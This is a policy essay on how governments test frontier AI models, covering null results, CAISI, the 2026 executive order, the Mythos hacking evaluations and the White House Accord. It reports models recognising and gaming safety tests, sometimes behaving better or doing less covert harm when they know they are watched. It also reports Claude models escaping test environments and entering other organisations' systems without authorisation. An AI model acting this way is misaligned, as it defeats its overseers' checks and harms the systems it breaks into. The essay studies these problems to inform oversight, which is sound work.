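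Tests of the most serious dangers will probably be harder still. In an article for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for sensitive material such as test questions about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The exception is sensible, since publishing such questions could help an attacker, but governments will find it hardest to check one another's work on the dangers where a shared result would be most useful.

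France's institute offered more practical advice for the same meeting, suggesting that testers with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform and what results would change the next step. The Network could apply this by asking each member, before a joint test, which results would make it raise or lower its risk estimate. Afterwards, anyone could check whether the members had changed their minds as they said they would. The Network has announced plans for further guidance, particularly on testing agents, but not for an exercise of this kind.

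## What a test that finds no dangerous capability can prove

The Network's exercises were about how to measure AI models. To find out whether a new model is dangerous, governments rely more on pre-deployment testing, in which a developer lets an institute examine the model before releasing it. If the testers find no dangerous capability (a null result), how reassuring that is depends on how often the test would miss a dangerous model.

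### How governments test unreleased models

In the United States, developers choose whether to take part in government testing. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and has renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release.

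The developer gives testers access to a new model for a limited time. The testers set it tasks, such as finding a weakness in software or answering questions about laboratory work, and compare its scores with those of older models. People have used the older models for months, so there is some evidence of how much harm they do. A new model that scores about the same probably isn't much more dangerous.

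Developers often give testers a version of the model with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses to discuss viruses, testers learn little about what it knows, so removing the safeguards makes a finding of no dangerous capability more convincing. But a test without safeguards can't show how well the public version would resist misuse. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

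President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a separate process. It requires several agencies to build classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't require developers to get a licence, so it gives the government no new power to stop a release.

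In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, to assess the models before the agencies decide.

### The joint tests of 2024

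Two detailed public accounts of pre-deployment testing date from late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In the earlier one, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff first ran practice tasks and checked the results for anything that might have held the model back. They then corrected their instructions and software, ran the full tests and showed Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release on 22 October.

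The institutes ran separate tests that together covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) then tested OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December, on the same subjects except safeguards. For the hacking tests, US AISI used 40 challenges from public competitions, and UK AISI used 47, most of them written privately. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. The table shows the share of challenges that o1 and the best of the older models solved.

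| Test | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|
| American, all challenges | 45% | 35% |
| British, at the level of a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| British, at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | 46% | 46% |

An official would conclude from the American results alone that o1 was better at hacking than earlier models, and from these British results alone that it was no better, and perhaps worse. Neither set is strong evidence. The American difference is four challenges (18 solved against 14), and the institutes' formula gives each score a standard error of about eight percentage points, a measure of how much the score might vary with a different choice of challenges.

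The results also depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt at each of the American challenges, o1 solved 35% on average and the best older model solved 30%, which is half the lead o1 had with ten attempts.

Scores like these also don't directly measure how dangerous a model is, because a competition puzzle may be unlike a real attack. The American institute therefore asked specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to read records of the attempts and comment on how realistic the challenges were.

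In both cases, the institutes told readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They also wrote that judging the size and probability of the risks would mean considering many factors they had not examined, and they left readers to make their own estimates.

### The evaluations that CAISI hasn't published

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Few have been published. The published ones include the two from 2024, a September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, an evaluation of the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If those five are the only ones, the public has seen fewer than one in eight.

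The three later evaluations tested Chinese models that were already public, and they covered more than dangerous capabilities. For example, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English. That may interest an American business choosing a model, but it doesn't help judge whether the next American model could assist an attack.

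In June, officials told CAISI to pause even these limited public reports while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Budd, 2026). In August, others in Congress began asking about the missing reports, according to ABC News.

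The White House has been equally secretive about its unpublished testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August it did not disclose what measures testers would use or when companies would start. The administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

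Some secrecy is reasonable. Test questions about hacking or biology could help an attacker, and developers won't share unreleased models with an institute that reveals their trade secrets. But CAISI could publish the subjects it tested and its overall conclusions without revealing much sensitive information.

Outsiders can't infer from CAISI's silence whether its recent test results were good or bad. If CAISI published only alarming results, silence would suggest that it had found nothing alarming. But if its orders are to publish nothing, it would be silent whatever the tests found.

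### How two people read the same null result

Suppose an institute tests whether a new model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. A dangerous model would pass 40% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time, because testers sometimes miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way with others.

The new model passes. Someone who put the chance that it was dangerous at 5% should now put it at

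(0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

The numerator is the chance that the model is dangerous and passes, and the denominator is the overall chance that it passes. By the same calculation, a worried observer who first put the chance of danger at 50% should lower it to about 30%.

Now suppose the worried observer thinks the testers are so easy to fool that a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time. The same null result then barely changes the observer's estimate.

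| | Before the test | After a null result, if dangerous models pass 40% of the time | After a null result, if dangerous models pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | 2% | not applicable, as the sceptic trusts the test |
| Worried observer | 50% | 30% | 49% |

If both trust the test, the gap between them in percentage points shrinks by more than a third. If only the sceptic trusts it, the gap grows slightly, from 45 points to about 46. The ratio of the worried observer's odds to the sceptic's grows much more, from 19 to about 43. They disagree more after a reassuring result, although both have reasoned correctly from what they believe about the test.

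Their argument about how dangerous the model is has therefore become an argument about how good the test is. An institute could estimate how often dangerous models pass by testing models that it already knows have the ability in question and counting how many pass. Until institutes do that and publish the results, each side can choose the figure that suits it.

People's beliefs about danger also affect how far they trust a test. Suppose both observers think there is an even chance that the test is good (dangerous models pass 40% of the time) or poor (they pass 90% of the time). After the null result, the worried observer should put the chance that the test is poor at about 58%, while the sceptic should put it at only 51%. Someone who expected danger has more reason to suspect a test that found none. Their suspicion can look like an excuse, and sometimes it is, but a fair-minded person in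 their position would also trust the test less.

### Why a dangerous model might pass

The 2024 biology tests show how much a result depends on elicitation. The American institute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without outside tools, it scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With software tools, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences (US AISI and UK AISI, in the same tests). Had the testers left out the tools, they would have reported that it was worse than specialists at this work.

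Testers also have less time and money than the people who use a model after release. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find techniques that would improve the model's performance and get past more of its safeguards. The institutes spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost. A state-backed hacking group could pay for more attempts, or spend months building better software around the model.

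The model may also change after the test. The early version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers correctly. The institutes adapted their own software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many tests. Finding no dangerous capability in an early version is weaker evidence about the released version, and weaker still about an upgrade six months later.

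A test may not cover the danger that worries people. Britain's AISI says it evaluates cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, models' ability to act on their own, and safeguards, among other things. Trump's classified benchmark measures only hacking. A model that does badly at hacking could therefore escape the "covered" label and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. An official who hears only that the model "passed government testing" could easily miss that risk.

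Comparing each new model only with recent ones can hide a gradual rise in danger. If every model is slightly more capable than the last, testers might find no important change each time, even though the newest model is far more capable than one from two years earlier. Keeping some old models in the comparison would make the rise easier to see.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a further problem that more time and money won't necessarily solve. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do, such as whether it resists being shut down. A model that recognises a test could underperform on the first kind or behave better than usual on the second, giving testers a reassuring result that they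 shouldn't trust.

Chinese models have also started to recognise when they are being tested. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, published results for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu on a test that Anthropic had developed, in which a model faces a fictional threat to its goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, over a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising such tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

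| Model | Developer's country | Evaluation awareness in Neo Research's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | China | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 17% |

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figure for Kimi, and a news item on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives those for GLM and DeepSeek. Neo Research attributes DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better behaviour. If that is right, tests of this kind will become less informative as models improve, because more capable models will be better at detecting them.

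The difference between the two countries' models also depends on the test. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, examined how models reason while attempting the company's own tasks. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, referred to the test's setup in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for the American Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 sometimes reasoned about a grader that didn't exist. LatchBio counted remarks about graders and reference answers, so its percentages aren't comparable with Neo Research's, but they suggest that this is no longer mainly a problem with American models.

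A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour. Constantin reported that the Chinese models adjusted theirs, but Chow described mainly a fear that they could. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, told Chow that developers' tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour" of a model once people were using it. How often models change their behaviour matters a great deal when a test finds no dangerous capability, because the result is still sound if a model mentions the test but behaves as it otherwise would.

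There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI. Models did more covert harm when Apollo removed their awareness of being tested, and less when it added awareness. At least part of their good behaviour in ordinary tests therefore came from recognising the test. Hobbhahn also reported that awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models that learned by trial and error.

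Most of these studies count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a developer's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. The developer examined the model's internal activity during a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, and found very high rates of unwritten awareness of being tested. Methods for reading internal activity are also imperfect, so the true rate is uncertain.

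In the worked example, evaluation awareness would raise the share of dangerous models that pass, perhaps from 40% towards the worried observer's 90%. But it might hardly matter for a test of hacking, where a model would have to hold back on purpose. This uncertainty is itself a problem because it gives anyone who dislikes a null result a respectable reason to reject it.

### Whether null results have moved anyone

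It is hard to find a clear public case of an official or developer lowering a risk estimate because a test found no dangerous capability. In 2024, the institutes asked readers not to treat either joint test as proof of safety. Unpublished evaluations may have reassured the officials who see them, but outsiders cannot check.

The public reaction to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test shows how easily people read their own views into the results. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, treated the findings on biology and safeguards as alarming, pointing to how well the model did once it had research tools. A sceptic could have pointed to its poor scores without tools and found the results reassuring, but the institutes had drawn neither conclusion.

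Even alarming findings often lead to no visible change. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examined 449 outside evaluations of advanced models. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, the researchers found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response. They found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings overall, but only one case led to binding action.

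Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the testers. Still, if warnings so rarely lead to a visible response, null results are even less likely to, because people usually carry on as before after good news. The lack of visible reactions to null results is therefore weak evidence that these results don't change what people believe.

Later tests have sometimes found dangerous capabilities that earlier tests did not. In the Report, early studies of whether AI helps novices with biological weapons were reassuring, but a later study found substantial help. The models had improved in the meantime, so the early studies may have been right when they came out, but it would have been a mistake to treat them as lasting reassurance.

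New tests can also make a model look less capable. DeepSeek's own report presented V4 as competitive with the best American models. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and found that the model did worse on some tests of reasoning, software engineering and hacking that the report had left out. Governments should be as wary of high scores on tests chosen by a developer as they are of null results.

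### Why a record of null results is still useful

Null results make later warnings more believable, because sceptics can ignore an institute that raises the alarm about every model it tests. They have more reason to listen when an institute reports a danger after testing many models without finding anything serious, as happened in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos model.

Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that the institute is alarmist. An alarmist institute would raise the alarm over half of all harmless models, while one that isn't alarmist would do so over 5% of them. Either would catch 60% of dangerous models. Before any test, the sceptic thinks a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the institute's first test ends in an alarm, that estimate should rise to about 10%. Now suppose instead that the institute first tests ten harmless models and raises no alarm. An alarmist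 institute would do that only about once in a thousand times, so the sceptic can almost rule out alarmism. If the eleventh test then ends in an alarm, the sceptic's estimate that the eleventh model is dangerous should rise from 5% to about 38%.

The sceptic has to accept that the ten models were harmless, which months of public use can help to establish. The sceptic also has to know about the ten null results. Unpublished results don't improve CAISI's reputation outside government, so publishing them now would make its later warnings more persuasive.

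A clear demonstration of danger also depends less on the quality of the test than a null result does. A poor test can miss a model's ability to break into a network, but a model that breaks into one during the test has that ability. The worried observer who dismissed the null result because the testers were easy to fool couldn't dismiss a successful attack for that reason. People could still argue about whether the test network was realistic, or whether the testers gave the model help that an attacker wouldn't have.

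They could also argue that the test had become easier or the testers more skilled, so that an older model would have succeeded too. Testers can check this by running the new test on the old models. If the old models still fail, the dangerous capability is new. If they succeed, the earlier tests missed it, and some of those models may already be in public use.

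## The Mythos model and the change of course in Washington

In February 2026 the US government declined to back the Report, which described criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not offer it to the public. By June, President Trump had signed an order on testing such models. The case is a good test of the three views, though it is less simple than those dates suggest.

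### Washington before Mythos

Trump's officials had spent a year dismissing worries about AI safety, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* collects some of their remarks. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained a general atmosphere of fear. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

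The administration published a framework for AI legislation on 20 March 2026, less than three weeks before the Mythos announcement. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* describes it as an attempt to give American companies largely free rein to keep them ahead of Chinese rivals. Despite its hostility to regulation, the administration had not turned against testing. The framework also said that government agencies should be able to understand what the most advanced models can do and how that affects national security.

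### The announcement and the British tests

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to secure important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, so a model that helps one can help the other, but no law required Anthropic to limit its release.

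UK AISI published its own tests about a week later in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

The other tests were closer to a real attack. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The older models had faced the same network, so the improvement did not come from an easier test.

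The ten attempts show that the model can succeed, but they are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, which could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

However, the simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. The testers told the model to attack in every case, so the results show what it could do for a hacker but give little evidence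 of what it might do unprompted.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a newer version in May, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Luck could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

The Decoder reports in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* that UK AISI had already estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate implies slightly less than a threefold increase in a year, and the second nearly a sixfold increase. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend.

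### From private meetings to testing agreements

About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about AI security and possible cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report relayed in Awesome Capital's *Axios* (2026).

Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, then called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) dates the meeting to 7 April, the day of the announcement, while GZERO Media dates it three days later. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News that the two had briefed the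 bankers on the cyber risks.

On 17 April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government and Anthropic were then fighting in court. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to a Trump adviser, Wiles wanted to hear Amodei out and determine which of the claims were nonsense.

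By early May, the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. According to Platformer, the White House cited security but also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the additional companies and government users. Anthropic denied that it lacked the computing power.

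CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Axios called them a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. NIST said they would encourage companies to improve their products and help the government understand AI's capabilities and the state of international competition. But a government could want to know about international competition without being worried about safety.

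Hassett went further the next day, saying in an interview that the administration was considering an order under which developers would release risky models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). American drug companies can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so this would have been a very large change.

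### The June order

The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than that. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he didn't like some aspects of the order. The delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, and from other technology industry leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

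The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The process described in the Federal Register is voluntary, and the 30 days may end long before the public gets the model, though news accounts can leave the impression that the government now reviews models before release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 a week after the signing, when agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the framework.

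The order doesn't mention CAISI, which had signed its new agreements only a month earlier. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, so CAISI can contribute only from two levels below the secretary. Its agreements with developers remain in place.

Most of the order concerns defence against hackers. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate fixes for software flaws. Officials must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, and the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

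Even supporters of testing found the result hard to judge, because the White House didn't publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump on 9 September to release it, and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to new models.

### The Accord

Over the summer, people began to worry not only about hackers using AI models but also about models breaking into systems without being told to. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

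Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the whole arrangement. The accord lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.

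The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei said the Accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

On 3 December, the signatories agreed to their first deadlines at a meeting attended by officials including Kratsios, who had complained about the atmosphere of fear. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors' work has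 no deadline.

### What did the persuading

Platformer, whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, attributes the change to Mythos. The dates suggest that officials first responded to Anthropic's own account of the model. Whichever date for the meeting is right, Bessent and Powell met the bankers before UK AISI had published anything about the model, so its published test can't have started the alarm. Officials could still have had independent evidence before the public did, because UK AISI may have shared its findings privately and CAISI may have tested Mythos too.

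Surprisingly, officials listened to a company they were fighting in court. Anthropic was giving up sales by restricting the model, which made its warning more believable. A sceptic could answer that calling the model too dangerous to sell was also excellent publicity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes another objection, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking tests. This may mean that Anthropic exaggerated how unusual its model was, or equally that the danger was real and a second company's model now posed it too.

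The NSA was soon using Mythos to search for flaws, so officials could check for themselves and no longer had to trust Anthropic or the British. The NSA's experience probably mattered more in May and June than in early April, although nobody has published what the agency found.

The British results were available when Wiles and Bessent met Amodei, and would have helped anyone trying to separate fact from hype. They may also have made the idea of government testing more respectable. In May, people in the administration and the industry told the New York Times that an American review process could resemble the one Britain was developing. This suggests that Washington was interested in Britain's institutions, but it doesn't show that the test changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

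Fear of an attack clearly contributed to Washington's change of course, since it was the subject of the bank meeting. But a demonstration of what a model could do triggered the change, before any disaster had happened.

There is evidence that Mythos was not the only cause of the change. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites two people familiar with a plan to have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. One said work on the plan began before the release of Mythos. The plan was narrower than the process in the June order, but it shows that some officials already wanted more testing.

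CAISI had also kept testing throughout. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May, only four weeks after the announcement, so it must have done most of them before it. The new agreements extended a practice that began with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The main change in May was that senior officials supported the practice more openly.

Domestic politics pushed in the same direction. Polls showed that only a minority of voters viewed AI positively, and many blamed data centres for rising energy costs. A government might also want early access to a powerful hacking tool for its own use, so even an official who thought Mythos no more dangerous than any other spying tool would have liked the 30 days of early access.

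### How the three views fare

The timing fits the view that events drive change. Washington took no visible action when UK AISI's estimates showed hacking ability growing faster over the winter, or when the Report described attackers using AI, but it acted within days of the Mythos announcement. However, the danger had also grown by then, which makes it hard to compare the effect of a report with that of a demonstration. The February Report described weaker models, and an April report that included the Mythos results might have had more effect.

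Expert institutions still mattered once officials were alarmed. The government could respond within a month because CAISI already had staff, methods and agreements it could extend. This is compatible with Haas's account of expert influence, in which a shock often prompts leaders to seek advice they could have had earlier.

Interests explain why the response was limited better than they explain its timing. UK AISI published its stronger results on 13 May. Eight days later Trump called off the signing, and the order that followed was weaker. If evidence of danger had been the main influence on policy in those weeks, the policy should have become stricter. Technology executives had objected in the meantime. Economic advisers feared delays to new products, while security officials feared a major attack.

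The case also counts against a simple version of the interests view. The administration had mocked AI safety, but it took a warning seriously from a company that was challenging it in court, perhaps because the danger was to banks and military networks that it already wanted to protect.

### How far the change reached

The three measures differ in which dangers they cover and in who does the checking.

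| | CAISI agreements, May | Executive order, June | Accord, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models? | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The NSA and other agencies | The companies and auditors they hire |
| Which dangers? | Threats to national security, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that misbehave |
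| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |

Goldman noted in May that the administration presented its plans as a matter of national security and said much less about existential danger than the Biden administration had. That emphasis is a reasonable response to a demonstration of hacking.

In an example with invented figures, an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will enable a catastrophic cyberattack and a 2% chance that humans will lose control of AI. The official judges the Mythos results to be ten times as likely if AI will enable such an attack as if it won't, but only 1.5 times as likely if humans will lose control as if they won't, because hacking is just one of the abilities an AI would need to escape. The official's estimates should then rise to about 53% and 3%. An official who reasoned this way would demand urgent action on cyberattacks and still regard loss of control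 as remote. In the earlier example of two competing states, a government that put the risk of losing control at 3% would keep racing whatever its rival did.

The Accord comes closer to addressing loss of control than the June order does. In June, Trump was concerned about criminals who use AI. By September, he had signed a document about models that break into systems on their own, after companies had reported such break-ins. However, the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, ties the word "alignment" to making sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A person could support that as ordinary computer security without believing that AI might one day permanently escape human control.

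The same statement repeats the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", a rare official risk estimate in words. Neither the June order nor the published accounts of the Accord include a comparable judgement about loss of control.

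## Whether developers' risk estimates have moved

AI developers see test results before most governments do, and their leaders talk about catastrophe more openly than ministers do. Five large American developers also reviewed the 2026 edition of the Report. Shared evidence should therefore be more likely to narrow disagreement among these companies than elsewhere.

### What their leaders have said

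| Developer | Earlier statement | Later statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, October 2023: a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Amodei, September 2025: a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, January 2023: the bad case is "lights out for all of us" | The company, November 2025: the risks of superintelligence are "potentially catastrophic" |
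| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, May 2023: signed the one-sentence statement on extinction | Hassabis, July 2025: the probability is "definitely non-zero" |
| Meta | Yann LeCun, June 2023: the idea that AI threatens humanity is "preposterously ridiculous" | Mark Zuckerberg, July 2025: superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" |
| xAI | Elon Musk, March 2024: a 10% or 20% chance that AI ends humanity | Musk, February 2025: about a 20% chance of annihilation |

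The two leaders who give numerical risk estimates hardly changed them. Amodei's later estimate of 25% was the top of his earlier range. The Report's first full edition came out between each man's two statements and seems to have made little difference to either estimate.

Meta's position appears to have changed most, but this compares statements by two different people. LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, still called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." in October 2024. When Zuckerberg expressed concern, he also warned that Meta would have to be careful about which models it gave away. Meta had begun spending heavily on AI, so it also had commercial reasons to be careful about this.

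Chinese developers have said less about AI risk. Zhipu signed the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, warned of a different harm. He told a conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but worried about its effect on society, mainly because it could take most people's jobs.

A developer can change its position on regulation while describing the danger in much the same way. Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", citing competition with China.

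Amodei stopped giving a single number in 2026, but his language became more urgent. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, though he said he did not mean to communicate likelihood. He wanted limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he considered the transparency laws and chip export controls that Anthropic had supported "not enough". In September, he called on the industry to slow down and warned that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). He said an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures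 time*, 2026).

His first concern in September was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could see this happening internally and didn't need a panel to identify it.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI carries no fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. He wrote that with the right choices, "we can make [the risks] very small" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

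This could express the same belief as the 25% estimate, though it sounds more hopeful. Suppose someone thinks the chance of disaster is 2% if people choose well and 48% if they choose badly, and considers good and bad choices equally likely. Their overall estimate is 25%, but they can still honestly say that good choices would make the risk very small. To tell whether Amodei's estimate has risen since 2025, a listener would need his figures for the risk in each case and for the chance that people choose well.

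### Thresholds, and what triggers them

Safety frameworks are stronger evidence than interviews because crossing a threshold commits a developer to act. In 2025, three rival developers reached almost the same judgement about biological weapons within three months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May, saying it could no longer rule out that the model could meaningfully help people with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for this kind of help.

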